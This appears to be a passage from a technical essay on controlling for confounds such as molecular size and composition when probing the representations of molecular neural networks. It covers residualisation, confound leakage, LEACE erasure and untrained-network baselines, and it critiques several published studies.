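Subtracting a noisy measure of a confound removes only part of the confound. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Across 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brings the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt lowers it only to 0.33, which is still statistically significant. Ice-cream sales still appear to predict deaths because they carry information about temperature that the ratings miss.

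In this example, 40% of the variance in the ratings comes from the true temperature and the rest is noise (a reliability of 0.40). Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious association in 92% of the runs.

A representation can play the part of the ice-cream sales. Suppose that a property depends only on heavy-atom count, that z contains only heavy-atom count, and that the researcher controls for string length instead. If string length has reliability α as a measure of atom count, and its errors are random, the scores with unlimited data are

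target-only score = 1 − α

ΔR² = 1 − α

partial R² = 1

Elabid and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.976 between heavy-atom count and SELFIES length, which would correspond to a reliability of about 0.95. A representation containing only size would then get a target-only score of 0.05 and a perfect partial R², because the little variance that string length doesn't explain is all due to size, which the representation captures completely. Reporting ΔR² as well would at least show how small that remaining variance is.

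This probably affects the residual scores from the SELFIES study. The string statistics leave roughly 5% to 7% of the variance in heavy-atom count unexplained, and about 13% of the variance in weight. Atom count and weight have a correlation of 0.95, so a rough calculation suggests that between a third and a half of the variance in residual weight still reflects atom count, assuming the leftover atom count is unrelated to the rest of the residual. The residual score of 0.592 for weight shows that the network contains information beyond the four string statistics, but much of that information may still be about size.

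The errors in string length are also systematic. A ring adds tokens without adding atoms, so a molecule with many rings has fewer atoms than its length suggests. If length were the only confound removed, the residual for atom count would partly measure how few rings a molecule has. Elabid and colleagues count ring and branch tokens separately, which should reduce this problem.

Larger samples make false positives more common because they make leftover confounding easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a standard test at the 5% level would wrongly find that a variable adds information. With 300 observations, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, the rate is 9%. With 30,000 observations it is 25%, even though the correlations are only 0.2. The rate is highest at moderate reliability, since measures that are almost pure noise correlate with almost nothing. Elabid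 and colleagues tested their probes on more than 79,000 molecules. With that many, almost any leftover trace of molecular size would be statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence for a signal beyond molecular size.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true confound and its measurement error together. When a study has only one measure of the confound, researchers can assume a range of reliabilities and check where the conclusion changes. Accounting for the error requires more data. In their simulation with strong confounding, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability took about 80 observations when the confound was measured exactly, 180 at a reliability of 0.8, and 1,200 at 0.4.

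Molecular researchers have an easier remedy, since software can count heavy atoms without error. However, atom count is only a stand-in for size if the property depends on volume or surface area. Kenny suggests that surface area is arguably the most relevant measure of size for binding, but both surface area and volume change as a molecule bends. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates* warns that authors often say they controlled for a variable when they did not. For many analyses, "controlled for SELFIES length" is more accurate than "controlled for size".

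### Who owns the shared variance?

When size and a representation both predict a property, part of the variance could count towards either. For ring count, adding Petersen and colleagues' separate scores for the baseline of composition and size and for the representation, then subtracting the combined score, gives the overlap:

0.706 + 0.909 − 0.958 = 0.657

Only 0.252 of the R² is unique to the representation, and 0.049 is unique to composition and size. The overlap between them counts towards the representation in a raw score and towards the confounds in ΔR². The regression can't show which is right, because that depends on how size, the property and the representation are related.

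Atom count may be a *common cause*, like the temperature in the ice-cream example. Suppose one coordinate of z records only string length, and a probe uses it to predict ring count. The probe can score well just because larger molecules tend to have both longer strings and more rings. Adjusting for atom count is appropriate in this case, because the question is whether z contains information about rings themselves.

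Size is part of molecular weight rather than a separate cause of it, because a molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights. Subtracting the weight predicted from the number of atoms therefore removes most of the property itself, so a drop in the probe's score doesn't show that the original score was spurious.

Size can also be a *mediator*, a step through which one thing affects another. If a chemist replaces a methyl group with a benzene ring, the molecule gains five heavy atoms and may bind more strongly because it makes more contacts. Adjusting for atom count removes this part of the effect and leaves the difference between the effect of the benzene ring and that of five typical extra atoms. This difference is the right quantity for asking whether the ring forms a special interaction, but it doesn't measure how much the replacement improves binding in total.

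Adjustment does the most damage when the supposed confound is a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect. Suppose that size and polarity are unrelated in a collection, and that a molecule's solubility increases with polarity and decreases with size:

solubility = polarity − size + noise

where polarity, size and noise each have variance 1. Among molecules with equal solubility, the larger ones must on average be more polar, or they would be less soluble. Controlling for solubility therefore creates a correlation of 0.5 between size and polarity. A representation that contains only size would have a raw score of 0 for polarity but a partial R² of 0.25.

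Adjusting for a composite descriptor can create associations between the properties it combines, which is a reason to avoid using one as a confound. For example, QED, a common score of how drug-like a molecule is, combines weight, logP, polar surface area and several other properties. Filtering a collection by drug-likeness before probing can have the same effect.

### When the residual score is higher than the raw score

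Removing a confound can also reveal a relationship that it was hiding, which statisticians call suppression. In the logP example above, suppose that larger molecules tend to have more oxygens, with a correlation of 0.7 between oxygen count and heavy-atom count. Let their standard deviations be 1.2 and 6. Molecules with more oxygens then also have more carbons, and the two effects on logP cancel exactly. A representation that contains only the number of oxygens gets the following scores:

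| Score for logP | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0 |
| Confound-only (heavy-atom count) | 0.51 |
| Target-only residual | 0.51 |
| ΔR² | 0.49 |
| Partial R² | 1 |

This representation has a raw score of 0 for logP, but together with atom count it predicts logP perfectly. The overlap, calculated as for ring count, is negative (0.51 + 0 − 1 = −0.49), so it can't be a share of the variance.

A residual score can exceed the raw score without suppression. In the earlier worked example, the score of the representation that contained only u rose from 0.09 to 0.47 only because the residual score has a smaller denominator. Comparing ΔR² with the raw score avoids this problem, since both are shares of the total variance. Suppression is present if ΔR² is larger.

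Neither case can occur when a linear probe can recover the confounds perfectly from z, because a linear probe for the raw property then scores at least as high as one that uses only the confounds. This probably explains why residual scores are lower than raw scores for all 15 descriptors in all three networks that Elabid and colleagues tested. If a residual score exceeds the raw score, the representation probably encodes size poorly or mixes it with other information.

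### Is size a nuisance or part of the property?

One view is that a researcher must at least residualise the probe target before claiming that a representation encodes a specific property. Otherwise, an atom count could produce the same score, and a model said to encode ring count might encode only size. Elabid and colleagues take this view of the descriptors most closely tied to string length, for which they say a raw R² is not sufficient evidence.

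One objection to residualising is that it discards real chemistry. Larger molecules are heavier and usually more complex, and a chemist who needs to know a molecule's weight or complexity has no reason to subtract size from it. Elabid and colleagues similarly argue that BertzCT's link to string length is not a simple artefact of counting tokens, because the index combines size with branching, rings and aromaticity. This seems right as a description of BertzCT. They support it with the cosine of 0.86 between the probe directions for BertzCT and aromatic ring count, but the two descriptors are also correlated at 0.86 in the data, so the cosine is better evidence about BertzCT than about the network.

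Psychologists have a similar dispute. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores* that subtracting what other variables predict is intuitively appealing but has undesirable consequences when the predictors are correlated.

For probes, the two views are mostly useful for different questions. The raw score measures how well z alone predicts the property, which matters to a chemist who wants to use the representation to screen compounds. ΔR² and the partial R² measure how much z improves the prediction once the molecule's size is known, so they are the relevant scores for any claim that the network has learned chemistry beyond size.

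However, the second view is right about how to read a drop in score. The two probes have different targets, so the fall from 0.948 to 0.592 for molecular weight doesn't mean that the network represents weight less well than it seemed to.

### Comparing molecules of the same size

Researchers can avoid fitting a size trend by comparing only molecules of similar size. One way is to sort the molecules into size bins and measure each prediction against the average of its own bin:

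within-bin R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − bin average)²

A probe that uses only the atom count can't score above zero if every molecule in a bin has the same count, even if the relation between size and the property is nonlinear.

Scores within size bins depend on which molecules the researcher uses to fit the probe. Fitting it once on molecules of all sizes tests whether that particular probe can distinguish molecules of equal size. It may fail because its weights mostly follow size, even if z contains the information. Fitting a separate probe in each bin avoids this problem but leaves each probe with little data. A compromise is to subtract each bin's average from both the property and every coordinate of z, then fit a single probe to all the molecules. If each bin holds a single atom count, this removes the confound from both the property and z, so it gives a partial R². This method still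 assumes that the same weights work for molecules of every size.

Molecular size still varies within a bin that covers several atom counts. In the illustrative collection from earlier, each heavy atom adds 14 to the weight on average, and differences between atoms contribute a variance of 400. If a bin covers five consecutive atom counts in equal proportions, the counts have a variance of 2. This adds 14² × 2 = 392 to the variance in weight, so size still accounts for about half of the weight variation within the bin. Bins with a single atom count avoid this problem but need many molecules. If atom counts have a standard deviation of 6, most of a collection falls within about 24 counts. That leaves about eight molecules per count in a sample of 200, and about 33,000 per count in the collection of Elabid and colleagues.

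Matching works better for yes-or-no labels, such as whether a molecule contains a sulfonamide group. For each molecule with the group, the researcher finds one without it that has the same atom count, and discards the unmatched molecules. *Current best practices and future opportunities for reproducible findings using large-scale neuroimaging* similarly suggests drawing patients and controls for brain-scan studies from a large dataset so that the groups match on variables such as age and sex.

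Matched molecules can still differ in any variable the researcher didn't match, such as the number of hydrogens or rings. Matching on more variables leaves fewer usable pairs. If molecules with the group are nearly all large, the pairs will come from the few sizes at which molecules with and without the group both occur, and the result may not hold for other sizes. Discarding samples can also make the task artificially easy, as Snoek and colleagues found when they selected brain scans to balance brain size between men and women.

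## What happens when composition is removed, and can a flexible probe recover it?

Two molecules with the same number of atoms can still contain different elements, so a stricter adjustment removes composition as well as size. Steier did this for ten networks that predict molecular properties from atomic positions. A linear probe cannot recover the removed information, but a more flexible probe recovered most of it. There are two quite different explanations for where the recovered information came from.

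### Ten networks and the HOMO-LUMO gap

Steier drew 2,000 molecules from QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules with calculated quantum-mechanical properties. Each has at most nine heavy atoms. Steier averaged each network's atom vectors and applied the representation-only procedure to the averages, fold by fold, with element fractions and atom count as confounds.

The main property is the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled orbital and its lowest empty one. It depends on how the atoms are arranged as well as which atoms are present. 1,3-Butadiene and cyclobutene both have the formula C₄H₆, but butadiene's alternating double bonds give it a smaller gap.

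Composition alone predicts the gap with an R² of 0.389, so a residual representation can score at most 0.611 without recovering some composition.

| Network | Trained to predict | Raw score | After removing composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Gap | 0.949 | 0.533 |
| ViSNet | Gap | 0.877 | 0.513 |
| MACE | Gap | 0.715 | 0.439 |
| MACE, pretrained on crystals | Energy | 0.786 | 0.364 |
| ANI-2x | Energy | 0.771 | 0.331 |
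| PaiNN | Energy | 0.656 | 0.310 |
| SchNet | Energy | 0.692 | 0.262 |
| DimeNet++ | Energy | 0.617 | 0.240 |
| MACE, 97 passes through the data | Energy | 0.289 | 0.101 |
| MACE, 30 passes | Energy | 0.342 | 0.081 |

SchNet's first layer is a useful reference point because it gives each atom a vector that depends only on its element, so the average over a molecule contains only information about composition. Its raw score is 0.390, and its score after the adjustment is −0.003. A probe can therefore reach a raw score of about 0.39 on this property without any information about structure.

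The two networks at the bottom have raw scores below 0.389, so element fractions are better predictors than either representation. Both networks' residual scores are positive, so they still add some information to composition. Adjusting for composition also moves the gap-trained MACE from fifth place to third.

### Does the training objective matter most?

Steier concludes that what a network was trained to predict matters more than its architecture. The best evidence comes from comparing networks with the same design. PaiNN scores 0.533 when trained on the gap and 0.310 when trained on energy. MACE scores 0.439 when trained on the gap and 0.081 to 0.101 when trained on energy. The energy-trained PaiNN and SchNet differ by only 0.048, although PaiNN is equivariant (it keeps internal vectors that rotate with the molecule) and SchNet isn't.

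The first version of the paper argued the opposite, that equivariant designs like MACE's make structure easy to read. That argument relied on the mistaken score of 0.78 for the pretrained MACE.

The comparison is imperfect, especially for PaiNN. The energy-trained PaiNN had a test error of roughly 30 electronvolts, which Steier calls poor. A regression on element counts should have a much smaller error, so this network may have learned very little. In addition, the gap-trained networks were trained on QM9, the source of the probe molecules, so their training data may have included some of those molecules labelled with their gaps.

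Training on the gap also doesn't make structure easier to read in general. The energy-trained PaiNN scores higher than the gap-trained one on all three of the other properties Steier probed: the dipole moment (how unevenly charge is spread), the polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts the electrons) and the zero-point energy (the vibrational energy left at absolute zero).

| Property | Composition alone | PaiNN trained on gap | PaiNN trained on energy | Best network | Best as a share of what composition leaves |
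|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO-LUMO gap | 0.389 | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.533 | 87% |
| Dipole moment | 0.199 | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.298 | 37% |
| Polarisability | 0.868 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 61% |
| Zero-point energy | 0.702 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 83% |

So the finding is that training a network on a property makes that property easy for a linear probe to read. This is narrower than the claim that the objective determines how much geometry a network encodes. It is also not very surprising, since most of these networks end in a short readout that has to extract the property in a similar way.

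Steier suggests that MACE learned the gap less well than PaiNN, but MACE's reported test error is lower, at 25.8 millielectronvolts compared with 81.8 for PaiNN. MACE's probe score may be lower because of pooling. MACE adds up a contribution from each atom to make its prediction, while the probe only gets an average over the atoms.

Steier's third factor is the variety of the training data. The MACE pretrained on millions of crystal structures scores 0.364, against 0.101 for the better of the two trained on QM9 energies. But the pretrained network was also trained to predict forces, and its representation has 256 coordinates instead of 640, so the variety of its data may not explain the whole gap.

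Steier also probed MACE's scalar and vector channels separately. The scalars predict the gap better (0.756 against 0.337), and the vector lengths predict the dipole moment better (0.586 against 0.379). These are raw scores, so composition contributes to them. The vector channels predict the gap less well than composition alone does.

### Two versions of the score that should agree

Steier also reports a partial R², calculated by regressing composition out of both the gap and the representation. With unlimited data, this partial R² would equal the score in the first table divided by 0.611.

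| Network | Coordinates | Expected partial R² | Reported partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSNet | 128 | 0.84 | 0.826 |
| ANI-2x | 1,008 | 0.54 | 0.691 |
| MACE, pretrained | 256 | 0.60 | 0.644 |
| SchNet | 128 | 0.43 | 0.538 |
| DimeNet++ | 128 | 0.39 | 0.440 |
| MACE, 97 passes | 640 | 0.17 | 0.167 |

For ANI-2x, the measured gain over composition is 0.331, well below the 0.422 implied by the reported partial R². The raw scores suggest that the measured gain is the one to distrust. Composition and representation together can't predict worse than the representation alone, so the gain must be at least the representation's raw score minus composition's score of 0.389. For ANI-2x that minimum is 0.382, which rules out the measured gain but not the implied one.

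The likely cause is noise in estimating the probe's weights. When the target keeps its composition trend, 39% of its variance is noise that the probe cannot explain. Removing the trend from the target as well makes the weights easier to estimate. Each fold has only 1,600 training molecules for ANI-2x's 1,008 coordinates, but the number of coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because SchNet has only 128 and also falls short.

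The close agreement between ViSNet's expected and reported values may be luck. Several of Steier's other tables give its score as 0.467 instead of 0.513. With 0.467, the expected value would be 0.76, which is below the reported value, as it is for most of the other models.

The mismatch affects one conclusion, that pretraining on varied crystals beats ANI-2x's hand-designed descriptors of atomic surroundings. The two scores should always rank networks in the same order on the same molecules, but ANI-2x is behind the pretrained MACE on one and ahead on the other. Steier treats the swap as within the error bars. The partial R² looks like the better guide here, so the evidence for that conclusion is weak.

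### Ordering isomers

Isomers are molecules with the same formula but different structures. Steier formed 38,784 pairs of them from 1,931 molecules and trained a logistic regression to predict which member of each pair has the larger gap.

| Network | Correct |
|---|---|
| PaiNN, trained on gap | 94.6% |
| ViSNet | 88.1% |
| ANI-2x | 87.6% |
| MACE, pretrained | 84.3% |
| DimeNet++ | 78.3% |
| SchNet | 78.1% |
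| MACE, trained on QM9 energies | 66.5% |

Comparing two molecules with identical composition controls for composition better than any regression, because no function of composition, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. Subtracting a composition trend shifts both vectors by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The part of the representation that composition predicts scores 52.5% for every network. Steier calls this chance, although chance would be 50% if the two answers were equally common. Probably one answer is correct in 52.5% of the pairs, and a classifier with no useful information always gives that answer.

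The weak point is the cross-validation. An average molecule appears in about 40 pairs, so if pairs go into five folds at random, about 32 of them are in the training data whenever one of the others is tested. The classifier can then learn where that molecule ranks among its isomers and reuse the ranking, without learning anything that applies to new molecules. Steier describes the test only as five-fold cross-validation and mentions no grouping by molecule.

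A rough calculation gives the size of the risk. Suppose that the representation is d random numbers per molecule, and that the training pairs reveal the ranking of all n molecules. An unpenalised linear fit then orders pairs correctly with probability

½ + arcsin(√(d/n)) / π

For 1,931 molecules, random numbers might achieve 58% with 128 coordinates, 70% with 640 and 76% with 1,008. A penalty on the weights would lower these figures. PaiNN and ViSNet have 128 coordinates, so memorising can't explain much of their results. The QM9-trained MACE has 640, and its 66.5% is no better than random numbers might achieve. ANI-2x's score is also hard to compare with the others.

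Keeping all isomers of a formula in the same fold would settle the matter. There are 150 groups of isomers, which is enough.

### Boosted trees recover what the regression removed

To check that the adjustment worked, Steier probed the residual representations for average atomic mass. This depends only on composition:

average mass = 12.0 f(C) + 1.0 f(H) + 14.0 f(N) + 16.0 f(O) + 19.0 f(F)

where f is the fraction of atoms of each element. Ridge probes scored between −0.003 and −0.002. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, scored 0.68 for DimeNet++, 0.85 for SchNet, 0.89 for ViSNet, 0.93 for ANI-2x and 0.95 for the pretrained MACE.

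The zero from the ridge probes can't show that composition is gone, because the procedure nearly guarantees that result. Regression leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with every element fraction in the training data. Average mass is a weighted sum of those fractions, so it is uncorrelated with every coordinate too, and the best linear probe has all its weights at zero. The same would happen with any network, or with random numbers, though the test can still catch a programming mistake.

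Steier reads the tree scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of analysis. The scores could also be right, which would mean that linear regression never removed composition. The two readings are compatible. A score of 0.95 on average mass is much too high as a measure of geometry, but it correctly measures what the residual representation contains, since the trees made accurate predictions for held-out molecules.

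The second reading matters more for anyone who uses the residual representation afterwards. Choosing a linear probe makes the remaining composition information harder to use, but doesn't remove it. Even a linear probe can benefit from it if the property depends nonlinearly on composition. For example, the number of carbons is the product of the carbon fraction and the number of atoms, so a linear regression on fractions and atom count can't fully remove it. When Steier regressed out raw element counts instead, the pretrained MACE's score for the gap fell from 0.364 to 0.325.

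Steier also trained small neural networks on the residual representations to look for geometry that linear probes miss.

| Network | Ridge probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| PaiNN, trained on gap | 0.534 | 0.833 |
| ViSNet | 0.468 | 0.789 |
| MACE, pretrained | 0.363 | 0.753 |
| ANI-2x | 0.327 | 0.607 |
| SchNet | 0.260 | 0.470 |
| MACE, trained on QM9 energies | 0.100 | 0.439 |
| DimeNet++ | 0.241 | 0.345 |

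Steier interprets the increases as geometric information stored in a nonlinear form. That can't be right for the top three scores, because they exceed 0.611, the most that can be explained without the linear composition trend. Even if PaiNN's probe predicted everything outside that trend perfectly, another 0.222 of its score would have to come from composition. The scores below 0.611 could be entirely structural, but given the result for average mass, there is little reason to assume they are.

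### Two ways for a confound to survive

In the simplest case, a flexible probe can recover the removed confound because the representation already encoded it nonlinearly. Suppose c is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and two coordinates of the representation z are c² and c³. Regressing c out leaves c² unchanged, because it has no linear relation to c, and turns c³ into c³ − 3c. Neither coordinate is now correlated with c, so a linear probe for c scores 0. But a flexible probe can recover c exactly, because c² gives its magnitude and, once the magnitude is known, c³ − 3c gives its sign.

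The other way is stranger: the subtraction itself can write the confound into the data. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, describe how this happens with features that take only a few values. Suppose that a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, is "yes" for 50% of group A and 52% of group B. It says almost nothing about which group someone belongs to. Regressing out the group means subtracting 0.50 from everyone in A and 0.52 from everyone in B:

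| Original value | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Each of the four values now belongs to only one group. A decision tree with cuts at −0.51, 0 and 0.49 identifies the group every time, but a linear probe still can't, because both groups now average zero.

Fitting the regression on training data alone doesn't prevent this. The researcher still adjusts each test example by subtracting what the regression predicts from its confound, so the adjusted features are partly calculated from the confound.

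Hamdan and colleagues test for the effect by shuffling each feature across examples before the regression. Shuffled features contain no information about the target, so any predictive success after the regression must come from the regression itself. In their demonstration, a small decision tree predicts which bank customers will open a deposit account, and the confound is the target itself, the most extreme case possible. With shuffled features, the AUROC rose from 0.52 before the regression to 0.98 after it. The journal version, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), reports 0.48 and 0.99.

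The effect also appears with realistic confounds. Hamdan and colleagues trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in 126 people from 6,016 features of their speech. The AUROC rose from 0.71 on the original features to 0.91 after they regressed out a depression score. With shuffled features it was still 0.84, so most of the apparent accuracy came from depression, which the adjustment was meant to remove.

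Skewed features also leak, and the leak grows with their number. When the target again served as the confound, a random forest trained on 100 skewed features unrelated to the target reached an R² of 0.23 after the regression. With 100 normally distributed features, its R² stayed slightly below zero.

An improvement after adjustment is a warning sign of leakage, but it isn't proof. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found that predictions were slightly better with sex, age and education regressed out than without this adjustment, and attributed the difference to leakage. Suppression can also raise a score, and only something like the shuffling test can distinguish it from leakage.

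Steier's test on average mass is very close to the extreme case, since the target is an exact function of the confounds. Leakage could therefore account for much of the trees' success. ANI-2x looks especially vulnerable because its descriptors include coordinates that are exactly zero unless the molecule contains fluorine, and few QM9 molecules do. After the regression, such a coordinate equals minus the predicted value for every fluorine-free molecule, which is a weighted sum of the other element fractions and the atom count. These numbers may be tiny, but a tree can split on them as long as they differ.

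None of Steier's twelve robustness checks shuffles the representations, so we can't tell from the published scores how much composition the regression failed to remove and how much it added.

### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the best-known method for removing a concept from a representation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that three conditions are equivalent for a concept with separate categories:

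- No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss.
- Every category has the same average representation.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with every category label.

If the averages are equal, a linear classifier's average output is also the same in every category. With a convex loss, replacing varying outputs with their average never increases the average loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well as any linear classifier.

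The eraser that achieves this while changing the representation as little as possible is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[z])

W rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For numerical confounds such as atom count, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error, which is enough for a ridge or least-squares probe.

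Unlike ordinary regression, LEACE calculates the new vector from z alone. It doesn't use the confound of the molecule it is adjusting, so it can't add information that z did not have. If trees still recover composition after LEACE, that information was already in z.

However, LEACE sometimes removes more than regression does. In the earlier worked example, one representation was the single number (c + u)/√2, a mixture of size, c, and an unrelated chemical feature, u. Regression subtracts the size part and leaves u. LEACE sees only the mixture, and can make it uncorrelated with size only by replacing it with a constant, which deletes u too. In wide representations this hardly matters. Steier's scores for the gap changed by 0.012 on average with LEACE, and the ranking stayed the same. The largest change was for one of the QM9-trained MACE networks, whose score fell from 0.101 to 0.068.

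LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and nonlinear probes often recover what it erases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, erasing one attribute from each pair. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 because the class averages were only approximately equal. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

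The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole and may not hold within subsets of it. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear probe could still detect the tube on new images, with an AUROC of 0.606. Similarly, if a chemist erases atom count across a whole collection of molecules, a linear probe may still be able to predict it among molecules with the same number of rings.

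Ordinary regression did worse on the same X-rays. Within each diagnosis, it made tubes easier to detect than in the unadjusted representations, raising a neural network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142. Most patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, so the average difference between images with and without tubes includes the effect of that condition. Subtracting the whole difference overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis, and the network can use the overcorrection to identify those with tubes.

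### Can nonlinear erasure solve the problem?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They reason that a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, and that erasing information is probably at least as hard as finding it.

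*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns projections that aim to match the categories' whole distributions, not just their averages, and describes the general problem as largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove a concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They find a smaller loss in representations from more capable models, which keep different factors better separated.

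In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder that receives the concept separately, so its internal code doesn't need to contain it. If the code is statistically independent of the concept and the autoencoder reconstructs every representation perfectly, their assumptions guarantee that no probe, however flexible, can recover the concept from the code. With real data neither condition will hold exactly, and independence is hard to confirm in hundreds of dimensions.

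Erasure may be the wrong goal for probing, though. It is necessary for publishing representations without revealing a sensitive attribute, but a chemist only wants to know what z adds to composition, and the added-inputs procedure measures that without erasing anything. With boosted trees as the probes, composition alone would already score close to 1 on average mass, so the gain from adding z would be about 0, however much information about composition z contains.

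### Leftovers in the target and in the representation

A confound can remain in the property or in the representation, and the consequences are different.

If the residual target still depends on the confounds c, even a linear probe can give a misleading result, as with the property equal to the square of the atom count in the last section. This is fairly easy to fix. There are only a few confounds, so a flexible model that predicts y from c needs little data, and one can check directly whether c still predicts the residual.

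A confound left in the residual representation does harm only if the target still varies with it. Steier's trees succeeded in predicting average mass because the target was unadjusted. Adjusting the target as well would have left nothing to predict, since composition completely determines average mass. Adjusting only the representation is therefore a poor choice for flexible probes. It is also much harder to do thoroughly than adjusting one property, because the representation has a hundred or more coordinates.

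Even after the target is thoroughly adjusted, a flexible probe may still legitimately use leftover information about composition. If a ring lowers the gap more in large molecules than in small ones, information about size helps the probe predict the ring's effect. Size alone would not help, because the adjusted target has the same average at every size.

### Checks to run

The following checks need no new data, and most take a few extra lines of code. All of them should use held-out molecules.

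| Check | Result to look for | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the residual target from the confounds with boosted trees | About 0 | The confound model was too simple; refit it with curves and products |
| Predict each confound from the residual representation, using the same type of probe as for the property | About 0; for linear probes this is nearly automatic | The probe can use the confound, so adjust the target too |
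| Shuffle the representations across molecules, then repeat the regression and the probe | About 0 | The subtraction is writing the confound in; use LEACE or give the confounds to both probes |
| Compare a representation-only score with 1 minus the confound-only score | Below that limit | The probe has recovered part of the confound |
| Compare the gain over the confound with the raw score minus the confound-only score | At least as high | The probe has too little data or too heavy a penalty |
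| For pairs of molecules, keep all pairs from one formula in the same fold | Accuracy barely changes | The classifier was remembering individual molecules |

The shuffling check can miss leakage that depends on how the confound and the features vary together. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, confound regression raised the R² from 0.29 to 0.42 although the feature had no real link to the target, but the R² stayed at zero when the features were shuffled. Shuffling only among examples with the same confound value revealed the leakage. For molecules, that means shuffling among isomers, or within narrow bins of composition when a formula has too few isomers.

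## Which other baselines does a score need?

A representation can have a high residual score even if training contributed nothing, because a network with random weights also passes on information about its input. Scoring an untrained copy of the network helps show how much training added. An estimate of the best possible score is also useful, because the residual score alone doesn't show how much of the property can be predicted from the input.

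### An untrained copy of the network

SynFlowNet is a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable starting materials, using documented chemical reactions. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied a version whose training rewarded molecules with a high QED, a drug-likeness score. They pooled the atom vectors from its last layer into 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules. They fitted linear probes for eleven targets: seven numerical properties and four yes-or-no labels, such as whether a molecule contains a halogen.

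The probe for size, which they define as molecular weight divided by 500, had an R² of 0.996. The drug-likeness probe had an R² of 0.59, and the halogen probe had an AUROC of 1.000. They then built a second network with the same architecture, left its weights at their random starting values, and fitted the same probes to its vectors for the same molecules. On every target, its score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. The untrained network scored marginally higher on size and molecular weight.

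Only the trained network can generate synthesisable molecules with high QED, yet its probe scores barely differ from those of the untrained network. A S and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the architecture and the atom features it receives, rather than learned chemistry.

A simplified case shows why random weights do so little harm. Suppose that x lists how many atoms of each kind a molecule contains, that a property is a weighted sum of these counts, y = vᵀx, and that the network just multiplies x by a random matrix A:

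z = Ax

A probe with weights w predicts wᵀz = wᵀAx, which equals y for every molecule if Aᵀw = v. With 256 coordinates and 100 kinds of atom, a random A almost always allows such a w. The probe then does as well as one given the atom counts directly. Real graph networks also combine each atom's features with those of its neighbours, so even a network with random weights can pass on information about small groups of atoms.

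### Plain descriptors

A S and colleagues also fitted the probes to ordinary descriptors, with no network involved. They used atom and ring counts plus a fingerprint that records which small neighbourhoods of atoms a molecule contains. The researchers left out weight, logP, TPSA and any count that defines the target. For example, they removed the rotatable-bond count when the target was flexibility, which is the number of rotatable bonds divided by ten.

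| Target | Trained network's score minus descriptors' score |
|---|---|
| Complexity (a formula based on ring counts) | +0.036 |
| Molecular weight | +0.016 |
| Polarity | +0.008 |
| Drug-likeness | −0.026 |
| Lipophilicity | −0.073 |
| Urea group | −0.077 |
| Flexibility | −0.202 |

These gaps come from a random split of the molecules. When A S and colleagues used a scaffold split, in which no core of rings and linkers appears in both training and test data, the network was now ahead on six of the eleven targets, behind on three and level on two. For drug-likeness, the descriptors' score fell from 0.612 to 0.568 while the network's rose by 0.001, so the network went from 0.026 behind to 0.019 ahead. The researchers suggest that fingerprints rely more on memorising scaffolds.

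The untrained copy was tested only on the random split, where it matched the trained network. The trained network's advantage over the descriptors on the scaffold split may therefore come from the network's architecture generalising to new scaffolds better than fingerprints do, rather than from anything it learned.

### Removing size does not replace this control

Size dominates several of these targets, but removing it may not separate the trained network from its untrained copy. The untrained copy also matches the trained network on polarity, lipophilicity and flexibility, which size explains less well. Its random weights pass on which elements a molecule contains as well as how many atoms it has. Residual molecular weight mostly reflects heavy elements such as chlorine and bromine, and both networks detect halogens almost perfectly. An untrained network would therefore probably get a high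 residual score for molecular weight too, although A S and colleagues did not test this.

The untrained control can't replace residualisation either. If training made atom count easier to read, a trained network could beat its untrained copy on every size-related property without containing any more chemistry. The two controls can be combined by calculating the gain over the confound, ΔR², for each network. The confound-only score is the same for both, so it cancels:

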